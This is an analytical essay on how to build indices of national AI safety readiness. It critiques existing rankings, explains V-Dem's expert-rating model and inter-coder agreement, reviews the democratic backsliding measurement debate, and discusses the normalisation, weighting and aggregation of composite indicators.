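Most AI indices use "readiness" to mean readiness to benefit from AI. *AI Ready* (2026), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines it as the ability to reap the benefits of AI integration. Of the six factors in its original framework, which include open data and research, only the one on standards has much to do with safety.

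The institutes behind the AGILE Index published a separate Global Index for AI Safety in February 2025, which they present as a measure of national safety readiness. It covers areas such as safety institutions, policy instruments, research and participation in international efforts. Researchers can find most of this information in documents and publication databases, so a country could score well without ever having handled an AI accident. The better-known AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies rather than countries.

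GIRAI's Trust and Safety dimension is a poor measure of AI safety readiness. Adeleke and colleagues include policies on safety, impact assessments, misinformation and compensation for harm, all of which belong there. But they also include each country's score on the Global Peace Index, which makes up 6% of the dimension. Because that index includes military spending, a country that spends more on its military can get a lower Trust and Safety score.

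### What to measure instead

A better index would score the capacities a state needs when an AI system causes harm or is about to. Each capacity can exist on paper or in practice, so Global Integrity's two kinds of score suit them well.

| Capacity | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | The state has a testing institute | Staff who have tested such models, and tests completed |
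| Access to developers | A law or agreement provides for it | Requests made, granted and refused |
| Incident reporting | Developers or users must report serious incidents | Share of known incidents reported, and how quickly |
| Halting a system | An authority may suspend it | Time from the order to the shutdown |
| Emergency response | A plan exists | Rehearsals held, and faults fixed afterwards |

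Governments need scarce and expensive specialists to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) for dangerous abilities. A government's total number of AI staff is a poor indicator of its ability to do this, because a data scientist who forecasts tax revenue may never have tested whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A better indicator is the number of people who have run such tests, together with a sample of their reports. Testing institutes have good reason to keep the most alarming results secret, so an index maker may have to rely on an outside auditor who has seen them.

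A government may have more or less access to AI developers than its laws guarantee. Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on voluntary agreements with companies, but it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only in August 2026. The EU would therefore score higher than Britain if an index counted only legal powers, but lower if it counted completed tests. The British arrangement is more fragile because a company could withdraw when a test matters most.

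**Incident reporting.** The number of reports is a bad indicator because better reporting raises it, as with police figures on domestic violence. An index maker could instead start from incidents that became public through the press or the courts, and check how many the authorities already knew about. If journalists uncovered 20 serious incidents and the regulator had already received reports of 15 of them, its detection rate would be 75%. This is probably an overestimate, because newsworthy incidents are also easier for regulators to notice.

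An index can also miss laws passed below the national level. In 2025 California, home to several of the leading AI companies, passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. GIRAI counts only national or federal frameworks, so that law would add nothing to the United States' score.

Italy's data protection authority used ordinary privacy law to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country in spring 2023, more than a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. An index that counted only AI legislation would have missed this power to halt an AI system. But the power to suspend services covers only part of the problem, because no authority can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

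Stopping an AI system that runs a government service can be harder than blocking a foreign chatbot, because people depend on the service. The Pioneer's opinion article *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India* argues that governments score higher in rankings for deploying AI but are not assessed on whether they can pause it or reverse its decisions. It cites a 2022 audit by India's national auditor, which found that eligible people had lost welfare payments because of failed identity checks and mismatched data. Frontline officials could not override the errors in real time.

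The Pioneer is less convincing when it claims that India, the United States and the EU are all far less prepared than their rankings suggest, since it offers no comparable measurements. It also faults Stanford's AI Index for leaving out reversibility, which Stanford never set out to measure. But its proposal to compare appeals capacity with the number of automated decisions would make a good indicator. If a system makes ten million welfare decisions a month and 1% are wrong, it makes 100,000 errors. Officials who can review 20,000 appeals a month can correct at most a fifth of them, and the backlog could grow by 80,000 every month. An index based only on the legal right to appeal would give that country the same score as one with five times the staff.

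**Emergency response.** A plan is easy to publish but may not work in a real emergency. A rehearsal shows whether officials can identify the system at fault, reach someone at the company who can switch it off and keep a hospital running without it. Index makers could ask for the date of the last rehearsal and the share of its recommendations that the government has carried out. Countries that set themselves easy exercises would score well, so every country should rehearse the same scenario.

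Halting and reporting deserve the most weight in an index that covers many countries, because every state that uses AI needs both and outsiders can measure them in days and percentages. Frontier testing is also very important, but only a few states can do it well, and the other states can use their results.

### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, which makes access to developers hard to score. Suppose such a country scores 60 on each of the other four capacities. If the index maker gives it zero for access, its average drops to 48 because it lacks an industry. If the index maker leaves access out, its average is 60. A country with a frontier developer that scores 60 on the same four capacities and 40 for access would average 56 and rank lower, merely because it has more to oversee.

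Two separate scores would solve this. One would cover what every state needs, such as incident reporting, the power to halt systems, emergency response and inspection of AI used locally. The other would cover oversight of developers and apply only to countries that host them.

Countries without developers still need information about foreign models, and they can get it in other ways. Kenya, for instance, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes that formed in 2024. To measure this capacity in practice, an index would check whether Kenyan officials receive test results before a model reaches Kenyan users and whether they have ever acted on those results, since membership alone shows neither.

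### Would readiness reduce harm?

All of these indicators assume that a prepared state suffers less harm from AI, but there is little direct evidence for this. Stanford HAI warns that persistent measurement gaps limit even its general chapter on responsible AI.

When a company releases a faulty AI update in fifty countries on the same day, researchers can test readiness scores by comparing how long each country takes to notice and stop it. Suppose the fault harms 1,000 people a day in each of two countries of similar size and wealth. If one country halts the system after two days and the other after twenty, 18,000 more people are harmed in the slower country. If countries with high readiness scores were consistently faster across many such cases, that would be evidence for the scores. Researchers would have to account for wealth, because rich countries tend to have both better regulators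 and better hospitals.

Independent auditors could draw a random sample of, say, 1,000 automated welfare decisions in each country and check how many were wrong and how many of those errors the authorities had corrected. Researchers could not rely on each country's own count of victims, because a country with good reporting finds more of them.

This approach works for frequent, moderate harms. It can't show whether a state would cope with a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, such as an attack on a power grid by an AI system out of human control. The only evidence for that comes from near misses and realistic rehearsals. An index maker should call the result a preparation score, since nobody has yet seen whether the preparation works.

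## Using expert judgement and correcting for disagreement between experts

An index maker can look up whether an authority has the legal power to suspend an AI system, but has to judge whether its officials would use that power against their own interior ministry, because no register records how much pressure they are under. V-Dem, the democracy project, has a similar problem with political killings, which governments try to hide. It asks experts on each country to rate how far the state respected freedom from such killings in a given year, from 0 (not respected) to 4 (fully respected).

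Two experts can give the same country different scores. One may know more, for instance because she has interviewed victims' families while the other has only read the newspapers. One may be stricter and give a lower score for the same facts. Or one may save the ends of the scale, 0 and 4, for the most extreme cases while the other uses them freely, even if neither is stricter overall. Only better-informed experts can make up for missing knowledge, but an index maker who knows how each expert uses the scale can correct for the other differences.

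### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two coders give the same answer. Suppose two coders check 100 countries for police use of facial recognition at protests. Both answer yes for 10 countries and no for 75. The first coder alone answers yes for another 10, and the second alone for another 5. They agree on 85% of the countries.

However, both coders answer no most of the time, so they would often agree by luck. The first answers yes for 20% of countries and the second for 15%. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would have agreed on 71%:

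chance agreement = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71

A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this luck. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

The coders' level of agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Of the 25 countries where at least one of them found facial recognition, they agreed on only 10.

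Measuring exact agreement on a scale with several steps can also make coders look worse than they are. If one expert rates four countries 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a stricter colleague rates them 3, 2, 1 and 0, they never agree, but they put the countries in the same order. This difference doesn't distort comparisons between the countries if both experts rate all four, but if each rates a different country, the one with the stricter expert loses a point. Most V-Dem experts rate only one country, and they disagree a good deal. Little and Meng report in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the standard deviation among experts answering the same V-Dem question is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly one point on a scale from 0 to 4.

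### How V-Dem turns ratings into a score

Many expert surveys publish the average rating. V-Dem instead uses a statistical model, which *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains in full. About five experts work separately on each question and state how confident they are in each rating.

The model assumes that every country has a hidden score, its true position on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives that score with some error:

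perceived score = hidden score + expert's error

The expert then has to choose one of the categories on offer. The points at which an expert moves from one category to the next are called thresholds, and each expert has his or her own. For one expert who rates one country in one year, the probability of choosing a particular category is:

Pr(y = k) = F((τₖ − z) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) ÷ σ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
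|---|---|
| y | The rating the expert gives |
| k | A category, counted from the lowest |
| Pr(y = k) | The probability that the expert chooses category k |
| z | The country's hidden score in that year |
| τₖ and τₖ₋₁ | The expert's thresholds at the upper and lower end of category k |
| σ | The typical size of the expert's errors, so a small σ means a reliable expert |
| F | The cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a random error falls below a given value |

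The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The invented experts below all rate a country with a hidden score of 0.5. The last column gives each expert's probability of choosing "mostly respected", the second-highest category.

| Expert | Thresholds for "mostly respected" | Typical error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 68% |
| B, who is stricter | 0.75 to 1.75 | 0.5 | 30% |
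| C, who is less reliable | 0 to 1 | 2 | 20% |

B will probably choose a lower category, and C could choose almost anything. In practice, V-Dem knows only the ratings, so it uses a computer to search for the hidden scores, thresholds and errors that together best explain all the ratings, giving more weight to reliable experts.

When Pemstein and colleagues simply averaged the ratings for political killings in the Netherlands, the margins of error were so wide that the range for the Nazi occupation overlapped with the range for every other period since 1900. With the model, the estimates for the occupation years were clearly lower than the rest.

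V-Dem also avoids counting the same opinion many times. An expert who gives Sweden the top rating for fifty years has probably made one judgement about the whole period rather than fifty separate ones. The model therefore treats any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation.

However, the model rates experts as reliable when their answers follow those of their colleagues. If four experts have read the same newspapers and a fifth has seen evidence of a secret programme, the model will rate the fifth as unreliable, even though that expert is better informed.

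### Aligning experts in different countries

If all five experts on a country are lenient, they will agree with one another, and their ratings alone won't reveal the leniency. V-Dem therefore needs some experts to rate more than one country. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of V-Dem's experts are "bridge coders", who rate a second country over a long period, and sometimes a third. If an expert on Kenya also rates Uganda and gives consistently higher ratings than Uganda's own experts, the model can infer that she is more lenient than they are and adjust her ratings for Kenya. The model also assumes that experts on the same country have similar thresholds, so it uses what it learns about her leniency to help estimate that of the other experts on Kenya.

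Few people know two countries well enough to rate both, so since 2016 V-Dem has also used vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that name no country or year. Every expert who rates a vignette has the same facts, so differences in their ratings mostly come from how they use the scale. A vignette for AI surveillance might read: "Police use facial recognition at demonstrations. A judge must approve each use and approved all 40 requests last year." An expert who calls this strong oversight has different thresholds from one who calls it weak. V-Dem's experts can skip the vignettes, but in some rounds close to 80% of returning experts have answered them.

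These links are still too sparse. Where a country has few, the model's estimate stays close to the average of its experts' ratings and cannot correct for their leniency or strictness. Pemstein and colleagues say they cannot rule out problems when users compare countries. The risk is real, because Coppedge and colleagues found that experts from a country judge it more harshly than outsiders do. No other personal characteristic they tested was consistently associated with the ratings.

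V-Dem publishes a margin of uncertainty, a range that should contain the hidden score with 68% probability. The range is wider where there are fewer experts or they disagree more. Even if every assumption in the model is right, about one hidden score in three will lie outside its range. The model also assumes that experts are right on average once it has adjusted for their thresholds. If all five experts believe the same false report, V-Dem will publish a narrow range around the wrong score.

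### Discussion and consensus at Freedom House

Freedom House resolves disagreement by discussion. An analyst drafts a report on a country and proposes scores, then defends them at a meeting with staff and outside advisers, who agree on the final scores. Between 150 and 170 analysts and advisers take part in a typical year, and most of the analysts live outside the United States.

Freedom House's meetings can correct mistakes that V-Dem's method leaves in place. An adviser who knows of a court ruling can tell an analyst who missed it, whereas V-Dem's experts never learn what their colleagues know. But Freedom House publishes only the agreed score, with no margin of uncertainty, so readers cannot tell whether everyone agreed from the start or several people gave way to a senior adviser.

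Critics have long suspected that Freedom House, which for decades received most of its money from the American government, favours American allies. Nils Steiner tested this in 2016 by comparing its scores with those of other democracy indices and checking whether the differences correlated with countries' ties to the United States. He found strong evidence of bias in favour of allies before 1988, but only weak and mixed evidence for later years. Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton had earlier found a bias against Marxist-Leninist states in ratings from 1972 to 1988.

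Raymond Gastil produced the scores with little help for most of that early period, and Freedom House moved to a larger team soon afterwards. The change probably helped, though the end of the Cold War may also have removed some of the temptation to slant the scores. Comparisons between indices can miss a bias that they all share. A difference in definitions can also look like bias, since Freedom House's concept is broader than Polity's.

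### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

A bias that affects every country equally would distort the trend without changing the ranking. Both V-Dem and Freedom House recorded a modest decline in the world's average level of democracy during the 2010s. Little and Meng tested whether the decline also appeared in indicators that need little or no judgement to record, using data mostly from 1980 to 2021.

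| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Governing party loses an election | No clear change since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes and seats | Falling, so winners are less dominant |
| Multiparty competition, from 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Leaders evading term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail | Rising since about 2000 |
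| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators, mainly about elections and limits on leaders, into a simple index. Its world average kept rising slowly after 2000 while the expert scores fell. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but that result depends heavily on India and China.

They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic. News coverage of democratic decline has grown, and experts may now judge the same behaviour more severely, much as the standards behind human rights reports have changed. V-Dem's model corrects for one expert being stricter than another, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time, so it would not detect all of them becoming stricter together.

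The obvious alternative is that leaders now weaken democracy in ways these indicators miss. For example, a government can get its friends to buy the main television stations without banning a party or breaking a term limit. Little and Meng accept that this is possible but argue that leaders do such things to win elections, so governing parties should be losing less often. But an unpopular government might need friendly television stations just to keep its usual chance of winning, in which case the rate of defeat would stay level while elections became less fair.

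V-Dem researchers replied in the same journal. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) challenged both the data and the conclusion. Among other things, they compared older and newer releases of V-Dem's data to see whether experts had been revising their scores downwards, and found no evidence of growing pessimism. This check would detect experts who had become more pessimistic about the past as well as the present, but it is less likely to detect experts who apply stricter standards only to new years.

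*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) falls between the two positions. It used observable indicators to predict the scores of three democracy indices. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less sharply than some of the original scores, and Freedom House's scores fitted the recent observable evidence worst. Little and Meng agree in their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that democracy is declining in at least some countries, so the dispute is mainly about the global average.

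The most direct test came a year later in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Of those surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country.

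Marquardt and colleagues tested whether experts' opinions about the world affect how they rate their own country. They asked roughly half of the experts about the world first and the rest about their own country first. On a scale from 0 (a substantial decline) to 1 (a substantial improvement), the experts asked about the world first rated their country's trend at 0.31, and the others rated it at 0.35. This difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02.

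The survey also asked about trends in restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with democracy. Experts who had first thought about the world gave statistically significantly lower ratings (0.63 compared with 0.71). Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep a general mood out of their judgements about their own field. But one question can hardly make experts much more pessimistic when nearly all of them already are, and it is a weak substitute for ten years of bad news.

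Marquardt and colleagues also estimated how much experts' pessimism could affect the scores. For a group as pessimistic as the experts they surveyed, the predicted change in V-Dem's indicators of liberal democracy since 2012 was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a group as optimistic as these experts were pessimistic, it was +0.04. They call this difference small, which is true for one country's score, but the average change that the surveyed experts recorded on these indicators was also only −0.03. A bias of that size could therefore create or hide the whole average decline. The estimate doesn't prove that this bias exists, because more pessimistic experts may have noticed more of the real damage in their country.

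The evidence counts against a large pessimism bias but cannot rule out a small one, and the disputed global decline is also small. So expert scores are much more reliable evidence of a collapse in one country than of a slight worldwide trend. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow has since questioned the terms of the debate in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), which distinguishes three aspects of objectivity. For example, counting lost elections takes little judgement, but deciding that they are the right thing to count still requires it.

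Public attention to AI surveillance could rise much faster than attention to democratic decline did, so an AI index would need a way to detect changes in experts' standards. Its makers could show experts some of the same vignettes every year. If their ratings of the same invented case fell from 3 to 2 over five years, the experts would have become stricter, and the makers could correct the scores of real countries. The makers could not use vignettes to detect whether experts had come to believe more rumours about their own governments.

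### One researcher per country, then layers of review

GIRAI, the index of responsible AI, works more like Freedom House than V-Dem. Each country's researcher must justify every coding decision. A country coordinator or regional supervisor then looks for gaps, and a global reviewer examines the evidence and the coding and can return the questionnaire several times. Finally, a central team compares answers across countries. Adeleke and colleagues keep archived copies of the evidence and a record of every comment and correction, and researchers can put difficult questions to a central forum so everyone gets the same answer.

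GIRAI's review process catches unsupported claims well, because a researcher who codes a draft law as binding has to supply the text, and someone else checks it. Most of GIRAI's questions are about documents, so differences in how strictly researchers score matter less than they do for questions about political killings.

Review cannot show how often a different researcher would have reached a different result. Reviewers see the first researcher's answer before they form their own, and people tend to stay close to an answer they have seen. Reviewers can also check a source they are given far more easily than they can find a missing one, especially in a language they don't read. This matters most for harmful government uses of AI, where an empty entry is already hard to interpret. Because each country has its own researcher, nobody can tell whether a long entry reflects a thorough researcher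 or a country with a lot to report.

Independent double coding would measure how far researchers agree. Adeleke and colleagues describe a series of checks on one researcher's work, but no second researcher who answers the same questions independently. GIRAI has about 68,000 data points, or roughly 500 per country, so a second researcher in each of 20 randomly chosen countries would produce about 10,000 pairs of answers to compare. GIRAI's makers could then publish kappa for each type of question. In the meantime, they could publish how often reviewers changed an answer, using their record of corrections. This would be useful, though a low figure could mean either that researchers were careful or that reviewers were lenient.

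### What a V-Dem-style design would require for AI

An index maker who wanted five experts on state surveillance and another five on safety readiness in each of GIRAI's 135 countries would need 1,350 experts. V-Dem usually recruits at least seven people to end up with five, and at that rate the index maker would have to recruit about 1,900. To match V-Dem's share of bridge coders, roughly 160 of the 1,350 would also have to rate a second country. GIRAI's entire network, including reviewers and coordinators, has a little over 160 members. The project would be about as large as V-Dem, which has 1,200 to 1,700 active experts in each yearly update.

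It would be much cheaper to add questions to V-Dem, which already runs a survey on digital society with its own experts. But many of those experts study censorship and online media, and may know little about police databases or the testing of AI models.

The supply of knowledge is a harder problem than the cost. Like separate search teams, experts on a secretive government's surveillance may all depend on the same few press reports and make the same mistakes. If each expert's typical error is σ and a share ρ of the error variance is common to all of them, the typical error of an average of n experts is:

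error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With a typical error of one point per expert, the results are:

| | 5 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' errors are unrelated | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Half of the error variance is shared | 0.77 | 0.71 |

In the second case, adding 95 more experts would hardly improve the score. V-Dem's model would not reveal the problem, because it estimates uncertainty largely from how much experts disagree, and these experts agree because they make the same mistakes.

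An index maker should therefore ask all experts how they know what they report. Someone who has maintained a camera network, or represented a defendant the police identified through it, has evidence that a newspaper reader lacks. If all five experts on a country rely on the press, the index maker should treat them as closer to one source than five, and publish a much wider range or no score. Experts also need a "don't know" option so that they don't submit guesses as ratings.

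Most people with inside knowledge of a country's safety readiness work for the government they would have to judge. V-Dem rejects candidates with close ties to senior officials, and the same rule would exclude most staff at a national AI safety institute. An index could instead recruit former staff, engineers at companies whose models the institute has tested, and staff from foreign institutes. Foreign staff who have run joint tests with several institutes would be especially useful because they could also serve as bridge coders, although some might hesitate to criticise a partner. If only a dozen countries tested frontier models, five experts per country would mean recruiting just 60 people.

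Experts should judge only what nobody can look up. V-Dem once asked its experts how many chambers a parliament had, but gave such questions to research assistants when it could afford to. In an AI index, assistants could likewise record legal powers and staff numbers, while experts judge how officials would use those powers and staff.

Secrecy can also put the experts in danger. V-Dem never discloses its experts' names, but it publishes their individual ratings under anonymous codes. This is reasonable for questions about elections, which hundreds of people could have answered. But if only four people outside the police understand a country's facial recognition system, the police may be able to guess who gave the lowest rating. For such countries, an index maker should publish only the combined score and its range.

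V-Dem began with a pilot in 2011, in which more than 120 experts rated 12 countries, one easy case and one hard case from each of six regions. It revised its questions in response to the results. A pilot of the same size for AI would show fairly cheaply where five independent experts exist, how many of them have first-hand knowledge, and whether they agree more often than by chance.

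## Combining indicators into one score

To rank countries, an index maker has to combine counts, policy scores and expert ratings into one number per country. This requires a common scale, a set of weights and a formula. The choice of any of these can change which country comes first, even if every indicator is accurate.

### Common scales

Most index makers use min-max normalisation, here on a scale where the lowest country gets 0 and the highest 100. The main alternative is the z-score, which measures how far a country is from the average:

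z-score = (value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread. A country with the average value has a z-score of 0, and a country one standard deviation above average has a z-score of 1.

Min-max scores depend heavily on the leading country. By Stanford's figures, private AI investment in China grew by a third, from $9.3 billion in 2024 to $12.4 billion in 2025, while investment in the United States grew from $109.1 billion to $285.9 billion. If the lowest country attracted $10 million in both years and an index normalised each year separately, China's score would fall from 8.5 to 4.3 out of 100. A reader who saw only the scores could think that Chinese investment had roughly halved.

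Extreme values also distort z-scores. If one of 36 countries invested a great deal and the other 35 invested the same small amount, the leader would score 5.9 and the others −0.17. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that z-scores are also hard to compare across years, because the average and the spread change.

Taking logarithms first, so that every tenfold increase counts the same, would raise China's min-max score for 2025 from 4 to 69. Raw dollars better indicate whether a country's companies can pay for the largest training runs, while logarithms better indicate whether it has an active AI industry at all. The right scale therefore depends on what the index is meant to measure, though index makers often present the choice as a technicality.

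An index maker can fix the ends of the scale in advance so that a country's score doesn't change when the leading country's result does. GIRAI measures policies against a maximum of 22 points, so one country's new law cannot lower another's policy score. But for most of the data that GIRAI takes from other organisations, Adeleke and colleagues set the scale from the lowest and highest values observed. Some country must therefore get 0 and another 100 on each of those indicators, however similar the countries are.

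### What an average lets a country make up for

Once the indicators share a scale, most index makers take an arithmetic mean, and some take a geometric mean. For three equally weighted scores, the formulas are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ÷ 3

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃)^(1/3)

The two formulas rank these invented countries differently:

| | AI capability | AI deployment | Safety readiness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
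|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| Country B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean lets a high score in one area fully compensate for a low score in another, because a point counts the same in every area. Country A scores 60 points more than B on capability and deployment combined, so its mean is higher even though it scores 50 points less on safety readiness.

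The geometric mean allows only partial compensation, because it treats equal percentage changes as equivalent. Raising A's safety readiness from 10 to 11 increases its overall score as much as raising its capability from 90 to 99. A would need a safety readiness score of about 27 to match B. An index maker who wanted no compensation could use each country's lowest score, which would give A 10 and B 60.

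A geometric mean needs a meaningful zero, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Under min-max normalisation, zero only means a country came last, perhaps by very little. Z-scores are unsuitable because about half of them are negative. GIRAI's auditors dealt with zeros by adding 50 points to each pillar score, taking the geometric mean and then subtracting 50. This method would give Country A 55.6 instead of 43.3, so the size of the penalty for imbalance depends on the arbitrary number added.

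The United Nations changed the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for poor health. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put far less weight on life expectancy in poor countries than in rich ones. A geometric mean gives the most weight to gains in whatever a country has least of, which in the poorest countries is usually income. A little economic growth there could therefore offset a fall in life expectancy in the overall score. Whichever mean they use, index makers should calculate how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another, for both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring countries.

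Neither mean suits a reader worried about accidents. Suppose Country C scores 10 on each of capability, deployment and safety readiness. Both means rank C far below A, although C has few AI systems that could fail. If C's capability and deployment rose to 90 while its safety readiness stayed at 10, both means would rise even though the risk of accidents had grown.

### Why a stated weight is not an indicator's real influence

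An indicator's effect on the final scores depends on how widely countries differ on it as well as on its weight, though people usually read the weight alone as its importance. Suppose an index gives half its weight to AI strategies and half to AI investment. Every country scores between 90 and 100 for strategy, while investment scores run from 0 to 100. Moving from the lowest strategy score to the highest adds 5 points to a country's total, and the same move on investment adds 50. If the standard deviations are 5 and 30 and the two indicators are uncorrelated, investment accounts for 97% of the variance in the final scores.

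Z-scores would equalise the spread, but correlations between indicators also matter. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who judges staff equally on publications, teaching and administration. All three have the same spread, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. The share of variation in the total that each indicator can explain is the square of its correlation with the total:

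| Indicator | Stated weight | Variation it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 33% | 23% |
| Teaching | 33% | 66% |
| Administration | 33% | 66% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because teaching and administration explain some of the same variation. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications.

Paruolo and colleagues then examined six published indices, using a version of this measure that also works for nonlinear relationships. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators had weights from 11% to 33%, but each could explain around 80% of the variation in the scores on its own. The weights hardly mattered because rich countries tend to be healthy and well educated. The Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, gave equal weights to two of its pillars, "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World",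 but one could explain about two-thirds of the variation and the other about a tenth, because countries that score well on some pillars tend to score badly on others.

Changing the weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues found that, for most of the indices, giving every indicator its stated importance would require a negative weight on at least one of them, so a country would lose points for doing well on that indicator. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes an algebraic method that makes each indicator's share of the variation match its weight.

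Index makers should not always try to make an indicator's real influence on the scores match its weight exactly. If every country had a tested plan for AI emergencies, that indicator would explain none of the variation in scores, but the plans would still matter. Raising its weight to compensate would magnify trivial differences between the plans. The weights in an arithmetic mean also set how many points on one indicator make up for a point on another. Index makers should publish each indicator's real influence beside its weight and explain any large gap.

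In GIRAI's audit, policies on fairness and non-discrimination have a correlation of 0.93 with the score for their dimension, and policies on environmental impact have a correlation of 0.70. Squaring these correlations shows that the first indicator explains 86% of the variation in the dimension score and the second explains 49%, although the two have equal weights. Adeleke and colleagues considered changing the weights but kept them equal because that was easier to explain.

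### Polity's sum

The US National Academies list aggregation among five common problems with democracy indicators, and Polity is the example that critics discuss most. Its coders give a country up to ten points for democracy:

| Component | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Competitive selection of the chief executive | 2 |
| Open selection of the chief executive | 1 |
| Limits on the chief executive's power | 4 |
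| Competitive political participation | 3 |

Polity's coders add up a country's democracy points and subtract an autocracy score built in the same way. Munck and Verkuilen objected that nobody had justified either the weights or the decision to add. Very different countries can get the same democracy score. A country whose elected leader faces the tightest limits gets seven points even if rivals can hardly organise. A country whose elected leader faces only weak limits also gets seven if competition between parties is fully open.

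The political scientists Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward found in 1997 that limits on the executive's power almost determined a country's overall Polity score. Researchers who used the score to study whether elections prevent war were therefore mostly studying whether limits on the executive prevent it. That may be a better question, but many of them didn't realize they were answering it.

### V-Dem's compromise between adding and multiplying

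V-Dem's index of electoral democracy has five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, the right to vote and freedom of expression. The formula is half a weighted average and half a product:

electoral democracy = ½ × weighted average + ½ × (product of the five components)

The average weights elected officials and the right to vote at one-eighth each, and the others at one-quarter each. Coppedge and colleagues give those two less weight because a country can score well on them through formal rules alone.

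They combine two formulas because they find the arguments for both convincing. Multiplying the components makes the whole score zero if any one of them is zero, which makes sense because it hardly matters that every adult can vote if the government fakes the results. Adding them gives credit for freedoms that are worth having even without others. Before Swiss women won the national vote, for example, they could still join associations, protest and read independent newspapers, unlike people in Mussolini's Italy.

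A country that is perfect except that only half of its adults can vote has a weighted average of 0.94 and a product of 0.5, so it scores 0.72, the mean of the two. A country with no clean elections can score at most 0.375, however free it is in other ways.

Multiplying also lowers the scores of countries with no particular weakness. A country with 0.8 on all five components has an average of 0.8 but a product of only 0.33, so it scores 0.56. A geometric mean would have given it 0.8. A score of 0.56 therefore does not mean that the country is 56% of the way to full democracy. Coppedge and colleagues report that their formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with purely additive, multiplicative and other versions, mainly because the components tend to rise and fall together. The choice of formula should therefore make little difference in studies of many countries, but it could matter more for a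 country that is strong on four components and weak on the fifth.

V-Dem goes further in its four other democracy indices, such as the one for deliberative democracy. They combine electoral democracy (P) with one additional quality (Q), such as the quality of public debate:

score = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × Q + 0.5 × P^1.585 × Q

Raising the additional quality from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to the overall score of a country with no electoral democracy and 0.75 to that of a country with full electoral democracy. The exponent was chosen so that a country with 0.5 for electoral democracy and 1 for the additional quality scores 0.5 overall.

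An AI index could use the same idea to make safety readiness matter more where people use more AI. For example, it could measure how much deployment lacks protection:

unprotected deployment = deployment × (100 − safety readiness) ÷ 100

Country A would score 81, B would score 24 and C, which has little AI, would score 9. This order matches the likely risk of accidents much better than the order either mean gives. The formula assumes that the two scales are comparable, which would need testing, but the score does get worse when deployment grows without safeguards.

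### The Global Peace Index and its panel

The Global Peace Index uses a weighted average. A panel of experts gave each indicator a weight from 1 to 5. The panel also gave internal peace 60% of the score and external peace, which includes wars abroad and relations with neighbours, 40%. It reasoned that countries at peace internally are likely to have fewer conflicts with others.

This is a weak reason for the split. If internal peace does lead to external peace, the external score will already reflect it, and the link isn't evidence of which matters more. The split also favours governments that keep order at home and fight abroad, since the people who suffer in those wars mostly live in other countries. On the index's scale, 1 is the most peaceful and 5 the least. A country with 1.5 for internal peace and 3.5 for external peace scores 2.3, so it ranks as more peaceful than a country with 2.4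 for both. With equal weights, it would score 2.5 and rank as less peaceful. The institute publishes the internal and external scores separately, so readers who disagree with the panel can combine them using their own weights.

### GIRAI's weights

GIRAI gives 60% of the raw score to government policy, 10% to civil society engagement and 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law. For the first edition, Adeleke and colleagues asked their core team to divide 100 points between the pillars, considering each pillar's relevance to responsible AI, relevance to policy and data quality. Government frameworks and actions together received 80%, and non-state actors received 20%. The second edition still gives government policy the largest weight.

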